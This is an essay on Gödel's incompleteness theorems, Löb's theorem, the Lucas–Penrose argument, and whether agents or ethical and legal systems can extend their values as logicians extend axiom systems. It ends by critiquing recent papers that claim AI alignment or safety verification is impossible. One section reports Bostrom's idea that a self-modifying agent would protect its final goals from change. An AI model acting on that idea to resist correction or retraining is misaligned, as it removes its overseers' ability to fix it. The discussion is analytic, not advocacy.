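# Can an agent extend its values in a principled way, as logicians extend axiom systems?

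## Incomplete theories, fixed goals and the question that links them

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published his two incompleteness theorems, which concern what axiom systems can prove. Roughly, any consistent axiom system that contains enough arithmetic leaves some questions about whole numbers open and cannot prove its own consistency. Logicians respond by adding axioms. Some of these are a matter of choice, but others, called reflection principles, state that what the old system proves is true, and anyone who already trusted the old system seems bound to accept them.

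Agents with goals can face a similar problem. When a person comes to care about something new, or a program rewrites its own objectives, little has changed if the old values already implied the new ones. If they did not, it is hard to see what made the change reasonable. The question is whether the way logicians extend a theory shows how an agent could gain values that are neither implied by its old ones nor arbitrary. The philosopher Panu Raatikainen warns in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* that applications of the theorems outside the philosophy of mathematics are much more controversial than those within it.

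### Theories and proofs

A theory, or formal system, consists of rules of proof and a set of axioms, possibly infinite, that a computer could list. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the whole numbers, has a handful of axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication. It also has an induction axiom for every property its language can express: if zero has the property, and the next number has it whenever a number does, then all numbers have it. There are infinitely many induction axioms, but a machine can recognise each one by its form. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule, so a machine can also check proofs.

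A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory proves every sentence. A theory is complete if, for every sentence of its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation. It is sound if it proves only true statements. A sound theory is consistent, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods.

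### The two theorems

The first incompleteness theorem applies to any consistent theory T whose axioms a computer can list and which contains at least Robinson arithmetic, a set of seven simple axioms for the whole numbers without induction. It states that T's language has a sentence which T neither proves nor refutes. Gödel's original proof assumed somewhat more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936. The second theorem states that if T also contains a little more arithmetic (some induction, though less than PA has), it does not prove Con(T), the arithmetical sentence expressing that T is consistent. Both theorems also cover theories about other things, such as sets, if one can translate the required arithmetic into them.

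Gödel's theorem needs each of its conditions. An inconsistent theory is trivially complete because it proves everything. The set of all true sentences of arithmetic is consistent and complete, but no computer could list it, so it does not count as a theory. Some theories contain too little arithmetic for Gödel's proof to apply. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition of whole numbers but no multiplication, is complete, as Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929. So is the theory of real closed fields, which covers addition and multiplication of the real numbers. Alfred Tarski proved this, and proved the same for elementary Euclidean geometry. Although the real numbers include the whole numbers, no formula in the language of real closed fields picks out the whole numbers, so the theory cannot express the statements on which Gödel's proof depends.

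If a theory meets Gödel's conditions, every consistent extension of it whose axioms a computer can list is also incomplete. This differs from the incompleteness created by deleting an axiom from a complete theory, which can be repaired by putting the axiom back.

The proof starts by coding formulas and proofs as numbers, so that "x is a proof of y" becomes a statement about numbers, which T can prove or refute in each particular case. This statement is used to define a formula Prov, which holds of the codes of exactly those sentences that T proves. A general lemma then produces a sentence G, the Gödel sentence, such that T proves "G if and only if not Prov(G)". If T proved G, it would also prove Prov(G), and therefore, by the equivalence, not-G. A consistent T therefore does not prove G. On a slightly stronger assumption, it does not prove not-G either. Since G holds exactly when T does not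 prove it, G is true if T is consistent. Smith (2009), in *Back to Basics*, cautions that this last step is safe only for Gödel sentences built from a standard provability formula, and that the popular explanation "it is true because it says it is unprovable" ignores the difference.

We get the second theorem by carrying out half of this argument inside T. Con(T) is the sentence "not Prov(0=1)". A theory such as PA can prove "if Con(T), then not Prov(G)", and hence "if Con(T), then G". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which a consistent T does not do. A proof of Con(T) in T would have been poor evidence of T's consistency anyway, because, as the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* notes, an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

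The second theorem also gives an example of a consistent but unsound theory. Adding the sentence not-Con(PA) to PA produces no contradiction, because PA does not prove Con(PA). But the new theory proves that some number codes a proof of 0=1 in PA, and no such number exists.

### Undecidable in one system, decidable in another

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Gödel's theorems concern proof within a particular formal system, and that any sentence one system leaves open is provable in another that takes it as an axiom. The theorems are often misread as showing that some truths can never be proved. Adding the sentence as an axiom makes its proof trivial, but Gödel also described a better way to prove it. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica And Related Systems* (Gödel, 1931) uses as its main example a system with variables for numbers, for classes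 of numbers, for classes of such classes, and so on through every finite level. A footnote states that the paper's undecidable sentences become decidable once suitable higher levels are added. The larger system then has undecidable sentences of its own.

Gödel was equally guarded about the programme of David Hilbert, the leading mathematician of the day, who wanted to put mathematics into axiom systems and then prove those systems consistent by elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols. Gödel wrote in his paper that his second theorem represents "no contradiction of the formalistic standpoint of Hilbert", because there might be finite proofs that his system could not express, though the theorem is usually said to have ended the programme. The logician Rachael Alvir, whom Wolchover interviewed for *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, takes the remark seriously.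 She reads Gödel as objecting to Hilbert's restrictive methods, but not to the hope that mathematics could settle every well-posed question, perhaps somewhere in an infinite series of ever stronger systems.

That seems fair to Gödel, though the way out he left for Hilbert in 1931 now looks narrow. Hilbert wanted to prove the consistency of a strong theory in a much weaker one. If ZFC, the standard axiom system for set theory, cannot prove its own consistency, then no weaker theory can prove it either. To get around this, Hilbert would need reasoning that is elementary in his sense but that systems as strong as ZFC cannot express.

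If undecidability is relative to a system, the main question is which axiom to add next. When T leaves a sentence undecided, T plus the sentence is consistent, and so is T plus its negation. Consistency alone does not favour either, and Wolchover draws the uncomfortable conclusion that truth starts to look contingent on one's preferences or assumptions. When the undecided sentence is Con(T), however, someone who takes the axioms of T to be true cannot sensibly add its negation, since true axioms do not lead to contradictions. Gödel argued in a 1951 lecture, quoted in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, that whoever perceives the axioms to be correct perceives with the same certainty that they are consistent, and so "has a mathematical insight not derivable from his axioms".

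### Löb's theorem

Trusting a theory T usually means believing that whatever it proves is true, not only that it is free of contradiction. The simplest reflection principle expresses this belief through infinitely many axioms, one for each sentence φ, of the form "if T proves φ, then φ". A single axiom would not be enough, because Tarski proved that no formula in T's own language defines truth for that language. When φ is 0=1, the axiom amounts to Con(T), so T cannot prove all of these axioms. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" for exactly those sentences φ that it already proves.

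The result follows from the second incompleteness theorem in a few lines:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".
2. Then T plus not-φ proves "T does not prove φ".
3. If T does not prove φ, then T plus not-φ is consistent, because a contradiction derived from not-φ would give a proof of φ. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside T.
4. So T plus not-φ proves its own consistency.
5. By the second theorem, T plus not-φ is therefore inconsistent, and so T proves φ.

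The post *Gödel II and Löb's theorem*, on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the same derivation. Koskensilta (2012) credits the derivation to the logician Georg Kreisel in *Kreisel, Löb, and G2*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. Löb's own argument instead used a sentence equivalent to "if this sentence is provable, then φ".

Goodstein's theorem shows how severe the restriction is. It states that every sequence of whole numbers built by a certain rule eventually reaches zero. The theorem is true, but Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove it. By Löb's theorem, PA does not even prove the conditional "if PA proves Goodstein's theorem, then Goodstein's theorem holds", which is obvious to anyone who trusts PA.

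### Goals, and agents that can change them

A goal specification determines what an agent pursues. It may be a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for better; a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes without numbers; or a list of principles such as "keep promises". In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) distinguishes an agent's final goals from the subgoals it adopts as means, and argues that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on which final goals it could have. One of his examples is an artificial agent whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Such an agent could become extremely good at counting sand without ever acquiring another final goal.

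A list of principles is somewhat like a list of axioms, but a utility function is much less like one. By definition, a utility function assigns a number to every outcome, so any two outcomes can be compared. If it resembles any theory, it resembles a complete one. Gödel's theorems are not about goals, and calling a goal "fixed" does not show that it meets the conditions under which the theorems hold.

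A self-modifying agent can rewrite its own program, including the part that contains its goals. Its successor is the rewritten agent or a replacement that it builds. Löb's theorem is an obstacle if the agent relies on proofs to check its successor. Bostrom expects such an agent to protect its final goals, because they are more likely to be achieved if it still has them later. He calls this goal-content integrity. It does not apply to subgoals, which an intelligent agent will revise constantly as it learns.

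Bostrom also lists situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose. If potential partners can inspect its goals, it may do well to adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal, so that they will deal with it. It may want to satisfy or frustrate other agents' preferences about what it values. It may already want to become an agent motivated by compassion. Or part of its utility function may take up so much storage, and matter so rarely, that the agent is better off deleting it. In each case, the reason for the change comes from goals the agent already had. Bostrom adds that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those goals are. Such drift may bring in something new, but it doesn't give the agent a reason for the change.

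### The problem of self-creation

*The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard 2018) presents these two kinds of change, one with a reason in the old goals and one with no reason at all, as a dilemma about people, adapted from an argument by Galen Strawson against moral responsibility. Suppose someone sets out to acquire a new value. If the value follows rationally from values she already has, she is only working out what she was committed to, and the "new" self was contained in the old one. If it has no rational connection with her earlier values, it came to her by accident or from outside, so she did not change herself.

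Callard tests the dilemma on a schematic case. Someone who cares about an end E learns that M would bring E about, and so begins to value M as well. This is ordinary instrumental reasoning, and she discovers no new ends through it. Suppose instead that she used to hate M. Getting over the hatred looks like a real change of ends, but the link between E and M cannot explain it alone, since she could have given up E instead. If she cared about E more than she hated M, or had other values that favored embracing M, then her old values determined the outcome. If nothing determined it, she embraced M on a whim, and so she did not make the self that resulted.

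Callard grants that drawing out the consequences of old values can take years and greatly change a person, but this leaves open how the person acquired the values from which she reasoned. Asking that repeatedly leads back to earlier and earlier selves, less and less able to create anything, until there is no self left. Free choices between equally good options don't solve the problem either. Jean-Paul Sartre's young man, torn between staying with his mother and joining the Resistance, chooses without any decisive reason. But if he already cared deeply about both, his choice develops an existing attachment rather than creating a new one. Callard thinks that the dilemma leaves out a possibility, and she bases her own solution on how people learn to value things.

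Reflection principles suggest another possibility. Callard does not make this comparison, and her argument concerns persons rather than axiom systems, but it fits the terms of the dilemma closely. Con(T) does not follow from the axioms of a consistent T, so a person who adds it does more than draw out their consequences. The addition is not arbitrary either, because the person's acceptance of T gives her a reason to add Con(T), and she has no comparable reason to add its negation. The extended theory does not prove its own consistency, so the same reason applies to it again.

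The step from T to Con(T) depends on trusting T, and that trust is not one of T's axioms. A critic can say that the person already had this trust, so in writing down Con(T) she only discovered a commitment she already had. Or the critic can say that using T's axioms never required this trust, so adding Con(T) is a new decision that still needs a reason. A defender has to find a sense in which accepting a theory supports the new axiom without already containing it. Values raise a further difficulty, because it is not yet clear what an agent who trusts her own values would be trusting them to do, whereas Con(T) has a precise meaning because provability in T has one.

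## Lucas and Penrose on minds and machines, and the standard objections

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, argued that for any given machine, people can see a truth that it cannot prove, so minds are not machines. The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose later defended the idea in two widely read books. No other attempt to apply Gödel's theorems beyond formal systems has received as much scrutiny. Most logicians think the argument fails, and it fails at the step from using a theory to trusting it.

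### Lucas's argument

Lucas argues in four steps:

1. A machine has finitely many parts, so it has finitely many built-in assumptions and kinds of operation. If we write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules, every run of the machine becomes a proof in a formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, this system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
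3. Anyone who follows Gödel's proof can see that the sentence is true.
4. So for every machine there is something that it cannot do and a mind can. No machine is a complete model of the mind.

One could build a second machine with the missing sentence as an axiom, but it would have its own Gödel sentence. Lucas also considers a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever. He points out that the additions have to come from some finite rule, and the machine with that rule built in has a Gödel sentence too.

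Alan Turing had already objected in 1950 that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone all machines at once. Lucas answers that he doesn't need to outdo them all at once, because a mechanist, who believes that the mind is a machine, must be able to name a single machine that does everything a mind does. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist produces a machine and Lucas then looks for its Gödel sentence. The mechanist can change the machine as often as he likes, but Lucas expects to win every round.

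### What the machine can prove too

Step 3 is too strong. Gödel's proof shows that if T is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, and T proves this conditional as well. Feferman states in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* (1995) that for any theory F that contains PA, PA proves that Con(F) and F's Gödel sentence are equivalent. So a person who has only followed Gödel's proof knows nothing here that the machine could not prove. To conclude that the Gödel sentence is true, the person also has to know that T is consistent.

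Paul Benacerraf raised a related objection in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967). He calls the machine Maud and asks what Lucas can do that it cannot. Maud cannot prove its Gödel sentence from its axioms and rules, but neither can Lucas. If Lucas can show informally that the sentence is true, he is using "prove" in a different sense, and Gödel's theorem doesn't imply that Maud lacks proofs of that kind.

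Most mathematicians would say they know PA is consistent, but the mechanist can choose a different theory. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, suggests PA plus the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain computation never halts. If it were false, the computation would halt, and PA could prove that it did. So PA plus the hypothesis is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis was an open problem when Koellner wrote, so nobody knew whether this theory was consistent.

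No machine can determine, for every formal theory, whether it is consistent. Assuming that people can do this already assumes what Lucas wanted to prove, that minds are not machines.

A theory that matched everything a mathematician can prove would probably be far harder to judge. Putnam (1995), in a review of Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind*, imagines a program for such a theory printed in a volume the size of the New York telephone book. We could have the whole text and still be unable to tell whether the program would output only correct proofs.

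Feferman also corrects Penrose's claim that a consistent theory always stays consistent when its Gödel sentence is added. The theory PA plus not-Con(PA) is consistent but unsound. If we add the true statement that this theory is consistent, we get a contradiction. The new statement implies that PA is consistent, because PA is part of the theory, but one of the theory's axioms denies that. Feferman notes that the addition is safe if every computation that the theory proves to halt really does halt. So before we extend a theory this way, it has to be right about certain things as well as consistent.

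### Lucas's replies

Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, in which case Gödel's theorem would not limit them. Lucas replies that our inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". He argues that people, unlike an inconsistent system, do not assert everything, and that they withdraw something when they notice a contradiction. He also considers a machine whose inconsistency is concealed by a rule, such as rejecting the longer of two conflicting proofs. He dismisses this as special pleading, because the machine would accept a rule of inference on one occasion and reject it on another merely for convenience.

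Lucas concludes that a mind may properly assert its own consistency. It cannot prove this formally from inside, but it can have informal grounds for believing it, and it can resolve to remove any contradiction it finds.

It is sensible to describe people as resolved to remove contradictions from their beliefs, but Lucas needs those beliefs to be consistent now, and the resolution is no evidence that they are. Lucas himself mentions that naive set theory, which had seemed like common sense, turned out to be inconsistent. Putnam adds that a program simulating mathematicians who change their minds would have to be able to withdraw statements. Gödel's theorem does not apply to such programs, because it requires a list of theorems that only grows. If a machine can withdraw statements, there may be no way to list the ones it will never withdraw.

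Even a person who knows that her own reasoning is consistent may not know that T is. Putnam accuses Lucas of confusing the everyday statement that mathematicians' methods are consistent with the complicated arithmetical sentence that Gödel's construction would yield for a formal version of those methods. That sentence might be, for example, the claim that a certain function never takes the value zero. A mathematician could study it for years without recognising that it had anything to do with her own methods.

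If the mechanist guarantees that the machine is consistent, Lucas can infer its Gödel sentence. The machine can too if it receives the same guarantee, because it already proves that its consistency implies the sentence. Lucas would say that adding the guarantee makes it a different machine, "the old machine with a 'new part' added", whereas a conscious mind can reflect on itself without an extra part. He may be right, but this is a claim about consciousness, and Gödel's theorem does not support it.

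Benacerraf's more general point is that a theorem yields philosophical conclusions only when combined with philosophical premises. Lucas accepts this in a rejoinder, *Satan stultified*, reprinted in 2003. According to an abstract of his reply, he also says that he never meant to offer a direct proof, only a recipe for refuting any particular machine a mechanist puts forward. Lucas thinks that mechanism loses all its content if the mechanist says that we are machines but cannot know which. That version is certainly less informative, but it still contradicts what Lucas asserts, and his recipe cannot refute it.

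### Penrose's two arguments

Penrose is more careful than Lucas. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he first concludes that mathematicians do not find truths by using an algorithm they could know to be sound. Critics mostly accept this, but mathematicians might still use an algorithm whose soundness they cannot know. Penrose finds that hard to believe. He argues that such an algorithm would amount to axioms and rules, and that mathematicians would hardly rely on rules they found dubious.

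In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) answers that the algorithm could be a simulation of a whole brain. One can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the program, in which case nobody would understand them well enough to find them dubious.

Penrose (1996) replied that he had meant to show only that an algorithm of this kind was far-fetched. It would have to handle questions that go beyond standard set theory, and he asked how natural selection could have produced it when our ancestors never faced such questions. This is a good question, but about evolution, and mechanists can answer it without disputing any theorem.

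Penrose says that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that he is concerned with an ideal of what people can see in principle. Putnam thinks this changes the subject, because the nature of ideal mathematics is a question about norms. In his view, if no computer program captures our norms, "in this or any other area", that is not a problem for physics.

Penrose's second argument does not require anyone to inspect the algorithm:

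1. Suppose that the theory F captures all of a mathematician's methods of proof.
2. Her methods are sound, so on this supposition F is sound. So is F′, which is F plus the statement that F captures her methods.
3. Hence the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But she has just inferred that sentence from the supposition, which is all that F′ adds to F. So F did not capture all her methods.

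Chalmers thinks this argument is far better than the earlier ones, but finds its fault in the mathematician's certainty that her own methods are sound. He shows that such certainty leads to a contradiction whether or not she is a machine. Using an idea of Löb's that Daryl McCullough suggested to him, he constructs a sentence G that is equivalent to "I do not believe G". He assumes that the mathematician can do arithmetic and simple logic, and knows what she believes. She can then reason that if she believed G, she would believe that she believed it, but would also infer from G that she did not, so her beliefs would be inconsistent. If she is certain that her beliefs are consistent, she concludes that she does not believe G, which is equivalent to G. She therefore believes G, and this makes her beliefs inconsistent.

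Penrose answered by restricting the argument to statements of the form "this computation never halts". Chalmers's G is not of this form if the thinker is not a machine, so a thinker who judges only such statements could trust herself without contradiction. This avoids Chalmers's derivation, but logicians who tried to make Penrose's argument exact have not been able to save it. *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* (2018) reports that it cannot be formalised straightforwardly in any consistent theory. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, built a system with suitable notions of truth and provability and found the argument invalid in that system.

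Chalmers's result rules out certainty about everything one believes, including what follows from that certainty, but one can still trust a particular theory one has already written down. Someone who adds Con(T) to T needs only to trust T in this way, and she can add it without claiming to have proved that the enlarged theory is consistent.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion in his 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are problems about whole-number solutions of equations that no human proof could settle. He allowed that both might be true.

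Suppose a machine produces exactly the statements that an ideal mathematician could prove, and all of them are true. By the first incompleteness theorem, there is a true arithmetical sentence that the machine does not produce. It does not produce the sentence's negation either, since that is false. So the ideal mathematician can prove neither the sentence nor its negation. Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine and that no problem is beyond human reason, but he did not think he could prove either. He hoped that a proof of the first would come once logicians had resolved the paradoxes about notions such as truth.

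Koellner checks all this in a system called EAT, which adds to PA a notion of truth and a notion of what an ideal mathematician can prove. He makes the mathematician very powerful to favor Lucas and Penrose's case. She knows all truths of logic, draws every consequence, proves only truths, and can prove that she can prove whatever she can prove. William Reinhardt had shown that Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of this system, and that she cannot prove of any particular machine that it matches her output. But it is consistent with EAT that some machine does, and Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 that she could even know that one does, as long as she could not tell which.

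Lucas and Penrose may have overlooked this last distinction. "There is no machine that I know myself to be" does not imply "there is no machine that I am". Since EAT seems to contain every assumption they relied on, Koellner concludes that they would need new assumptions or a different framework to establish their conclusion. The richer system he built for Penrose's second argument can neither prove nor refute either half of the disjunction.

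It is less clear how far the disjunction applies to actual people. The logician George Boolos, whom Feferman quotes, thought it far from obvious what it means to call a mind a finite machine, and Koellner is sceptical of the terms of the debate. Alvir told Wolchover that the mathematical results alone cannot settle whether there are questions with no solution.

None of this affects Gödel's remark, in the same lecture, that anyone who sees that a theory's axioms are correct also sees that the theory is consistent. Lucas wrongly supposed that a person can see that any theory she is given is consistent.

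### Systems without axioms

Lucas and Penrose at least applied the incompleteness theorems to something that could be a formal system, but many other writers have applied them to religions, political doctrines and societies. In *Incompleteness Everywhere*, a chapter of his book on the uses and abuses of the theorems, Franzén traces this temptation to the words "complete", "consistent" and "system", which have ordinary meanings as well as technical ones.

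People say, for instance, that by Gödel's theorem the Bible must be incomplete or inconsistent. Franzén, who commented on such claims on a website called *Gödel on the net*, objects that the Bible has no formal language, axioms or rules of inference, so what follows from it is a matter of interpretation and belief. The Bible is incomplete in the sense that it leaves questions open, but so is everything else, and we can see this without Gödel's theorem. The US Constitution, for example, does not say whether members of Congress may dance the polka in the chamber.

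In a more ambitious example, the French writer Régis Debray argued that no society can hold itself together through its own elements alone, so it must refer to something outside itself, such as a founder or a sacred text. He presented this as a generalisation of Gödel's theorem. The physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont replied in *Intellectual Impostures* (1998) that the theorem has no logical connection with how societies organise themselves. Debray may still be right about societies, but he would have to show it with evidence from history or sociology.

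### Five tests

Anyone who applies the incompleteness theorems to a new subject should be able to answer five questions:

1. Is there a theory, with an exact language, axioms and rules of proof?
2. Could a computer list the axioms?
3. Does the theory contain enough arithmetic?
4. Is the undecided sentence about the subject at issue? If we added PA to a formalised penal code, Gödel's proof would give us an undecided sentence about numbers, which would tell us nothing about theft.
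5. Do we know that the theory is consistent, or are we assuming it?

Debray's argument fails at the first question. Lucas's does much better. If the mind is a machine of the kind he describes, there is a theory with listable axioms and enough arithmetic. The undecided sentence is also relevant, because he is asking what minds can prove in arithmetic. His argument fails only at the last question, but that is enough to defeat it.

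An argument that fails these tests can still be a useful analogy, but the theorem doesn't support it. Someone who draws the analogy has to say what corresponds to axioms, proof and contradiction in the new subject. If she also wants to borrow the step from T to Con(T), she has to identify the counterpart of Con(T) and explain why anyone who accepts the starting point has a reason to accept it. In logic, the reason is that true axioms cannot lead to a contradiction, and an analogy needs its own reason.

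## Arguments that no fixed set of values can be complete

Several writers have tried to extend incompleteness to ethics, law and the goals of AI systems. Their arguments concern three different kinds of gap. A goal specification may leave open what the agent should prefer in some cases. An agent with a fully specified goal may be unable to prove which act serves it. And people may have no general procedure for verifying that an agent pursues the goal they intended. Only the first kind of gap would make an agent's values incomplete. The arguments from Gödel's theorems and related results do not establish that such a gap exists, though some of them show limits on applying and verifying goals.

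### A goal that depends on whether a program halts

Suppose an agent gets 1 if a certain program never halts and 0 if it does. The program checks every proof in PA in turn and halts if it finds a proof of 0=1, so it runs forever exactly when PA is consistent. If PA is consistent, an agent that relies only on PA cannot prove that the program never halts, because that would prove Con(PA). An agent watching the program would eventually see it halt if it did, but no amount of waiting would show that it never will.

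The utility function gives each of the two possible outcomes a number, so the agent's goal has no gap. The gap is in the agent's beliefs, because it doesn't know which outcome it will get.

An agent may not need a proof that PA is consistent to decide how to act. Suppose it can choose between a sure utility of 0.9 and a gamble that yields 1 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise. If it is 95% confident that PA is consistent, the gamble is worth 0.95 on average, so it should gamble. If it later adds Con(PA) to its axioms, it can prove that the gamble will yield 1. Its utility function stays the same, so in this case the kind of extension logicians study changes only the agent's beliefs.

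We can make the task harder by showing the agent a new program every day and giving it one point each time it correctly says whether that program halts. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program, so no computer program is guaranteed a perfect score. Yet the scoring rule fits in one sentence and covers every case, so a utility function can be complete even if nobody can compute it.

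### Ethical theories as axiom systems

The philosopher Elad Uzan argues that Gödel's theorems limit ethics in "The incompleteness of ethics", an essay for *Aeon* excerpted at length in (Roughly) Daily's *This incompleteness is all we have*. Uzan compares ethical theories with theories in physics. Newton derived predictions from a few laws of motion. Similarly, a consequentialist reasons about particular cases from the principle that actions should maximise wellbeing, and a deontologist reasons about them from duties and rights. An AI system could do this reasoning, but because of incompleteness Uzan asks whether there are "true ethical propositions that no machine, no matter how advanced, can ever prove".

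This is a better argument than the one about the Bible, because people do apply moral principles by deduction. Someone who thinks that all lying is wrong, and that a certain answer would be a lie, ought to conclude that giving the answer is wrong. So we could try to write a moral theory that meets the conditions of Gödel's theorem. Let V be a theory that contains PA, codes acts as numbers and has a predicate "permitted". Its only moral axiom is that an act is permitted exactly when its number is on a certain finite list.

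If V is consistent, it is incomplete. But as with the formalised penal code, its Gödel sentence, which is equivalent to Con(V), is about numbers, not about what is permitted. V still settles whether each particular act is permitted, because it can prove whether the act's number is on the list. V is a bad moral theory, but it shows that a theory can be incomplete without leaving any act undecided.

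Con(V) still matters to anyone who lives by V. If V were inconsistent, it would prove that every act is both permitted and not permitted, so nobody could use it as a guide. But Con(V) concerns whether we can rely on V, and adds no further verdict about what to do.

A defender of Uzan can do better by choosing a moral principle whose verdicts depend on arithmetic. Suppose we add to V an axiom that people must keep their promises, and Ann has promised Ben her house if a program that searches for a contradiction in V never halts. If V is sound, it neither proves nor refutes the sentence "Ann owes Ben the house". A consequentialist can face the same problem without such a promise. If the future has no end, which of two acts produces more wellbeing may depend on whether some process ever stops.

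So the defender is right that a consistent set of moral axioms can leave a moral verdict undecided for the reason Gödel identified. But the open question here is how to apply the axiom about promises. That axiom already determines what Ann owes, given the facts about the program, and the missing fact is mathematical. Someone who trusts V can add Con(V) and conclude that Ann owes Ben the house, thereby learning what their existing values require without gaining a new one.

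In Ann's case, arithmetic makes the undecided sentence true. If V left open a question that did not depend on arithmetic, such as whether animals have rights, we could call one answer "true but unprovable" only if we had a standard of moral truth other than V's axioms. Uzan may have such a standard, but Gödel's theorem does not provide it.

Uzan's question is also about all machines, while Gödel's theorem gives each theory its own unprovable sentence. A machine that uses V plus Con(V) can immediately prove that Ann owes Ben the house. (Roughly) Daily concludes from Uzan's argument that deciding what is right will always be our burden. That may be true, but people who reason from V are no better off than a machine that does, for the same reason that Lucas's argument failed.

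In practice, limits on time and computing power matter much more than Gödel's incompleteness theorems. *ethics vs intelligence*, a 2012 message to the ExI mailing list, points out that moral systems leave cases undecidable even without the theorems, since finite minds often cannot work out all the consequences of an act.

### Gaps in the law

In *Some Lessons About the Law From Self-Referential Problems in Mathematics* (1992), the law professor Rogers and the mathematician Molzon draw a similar comparison between legal systems and axiom systems. They treat a legal rule as a statement that if certain facts hold, a certain action is required or permitted. The counterpart of mathematical truth is what a court with jurisdiction would decide. The law contains rules about which rules count as law, so it can refer to itself, as arithmetic can through Gödel's coding. Rogers and Molzon conclude that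 no legal system can have a derivable rule for every situation. They argue that critics therefore should not reject a constitution merely because it leaves some questions open.

One of their examples comes from conflicts between jurisdictions. Suppose that state A requires its courts to decide a case by the law of state B, including B's rules about which state's law to apply, and that B's rules refer the case back to A in the same way. Nobody can then determine whose law applies.

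This is a real gap in the law, but it differs from Gödel's. If a theory is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, whereas nothing makes either state's law the right one here. Legislators can also close the gap with one clause stating that a reference to another state's law leaves out that state's rules about which law to apply. Rogers and Molzon find this remedy unsatisfying because lawyers sometimes apply the whole of another state's law, but it works, whereas no finite number of new axioms would complete PA.

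The law also fits the conditions of Gödel's theorem poorly. Its language is inexact enough that lawyers can argue for years about what a "duty of care" requires. Rogers and Molzon trace the authority of all legal rules to what the people and institutions with real power will accept, and it is hard to see how a computer could list what they will accept. They add that almost any language rich enough for law can describe arithmetic. But Gödel's theorem requires axioms that prove things about numbers, which a language alone does not provide.

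Rogers and Molzon apply their conclusion to a dispute between two philosophers of law. H.L.A. Hart held that a developed legal system rests on a social rule for recognising law, such as "whatever Parliament enacts is law". Ronald Dworkin objected that this rule doesn't settle what judges should do if Parliament enacts a law that no later Parliament may repeal. Rogers and Molzon reply that every legal system has unsettled questions like this one, so it is no reason to reject Hart's theory. They may be right about legal systems, but even if Gödel's theorem applied to them, this gap would still count against Hart's theory, because we could answer the question it leaves open.

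### Unprovable truths and unsafe machines

Some recent papers use incompleteness to argue that people cannot fully align AI systems, that is, make them act as people intend. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that a generally intelligent system must be able to carry out any computation. Whatever formal framework it works in, it will therefore meet true propositions that it cannot prove there, and will have to fall back on heuristics or outside data, which may make its behaviour unpredictable. Adding constraints produces a larger framework that is also incomplete. The paper concludes that misalignment is inevitable, and recommends a variety of competing AI systems so that none becomes dominant. *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*, published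 by King's College London, the university of one of the researchers, likewise presents the result as showing that perfect guaranteed alignment is impossible.

But an agent can behave predictably when it has no proof. For example, it might do nothing if it has searched for an hour without finding one. An agent that acts only when it can prove the act is safe may refuse some safe acts because of incompleteness, but it will not commit unsafe ones if its theory is sound and describes its situation correctly. And a computer that can run any program may be running a very simple one. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues would need to show that the unprovable propositions affect what the agent should do, and that the agent will handle them badly.

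Two other papers use a version of incompleteness that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It concerns the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of symbols x, which is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Most long strings have high complexity, because they have no pattern that would let a short program print them. Chaitin showed that a sound theory T cannot prove "K(x) > n" for any string x once n is large enough.

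To see why, suppose T proves that a particular string has complexity greater than a million bits. We can write a program that searches through T's proofs until it finds such a proof, and then prints the string. If the search routine takes 10,000 bits, the program needs only about 20 more to store the number one million. So a program of roughly 10,020 bits prints a string that supposedly needs more than a million, which is impossible.

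In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) applies this to whether an AI system complies with a policy. Here x encodes an input, the system's output and the policy, and P(x) means that the output complies. Hasan proves that, for large n, T cannot prove the statement "P(x) and K(x) > n", and concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity.

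This does not follow, because the claim about K(x) is unprovable by itself, while P(x) may be easy to prove. For example, a self-driving car might be required not to exceed 30 miles per hour. The camera images in x may contain so much random detail that K(x) is enormous, but checking compliance only requires comparing two numbers. Hasan's recommendation that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output is sensible, but it works only when such a proof exists.

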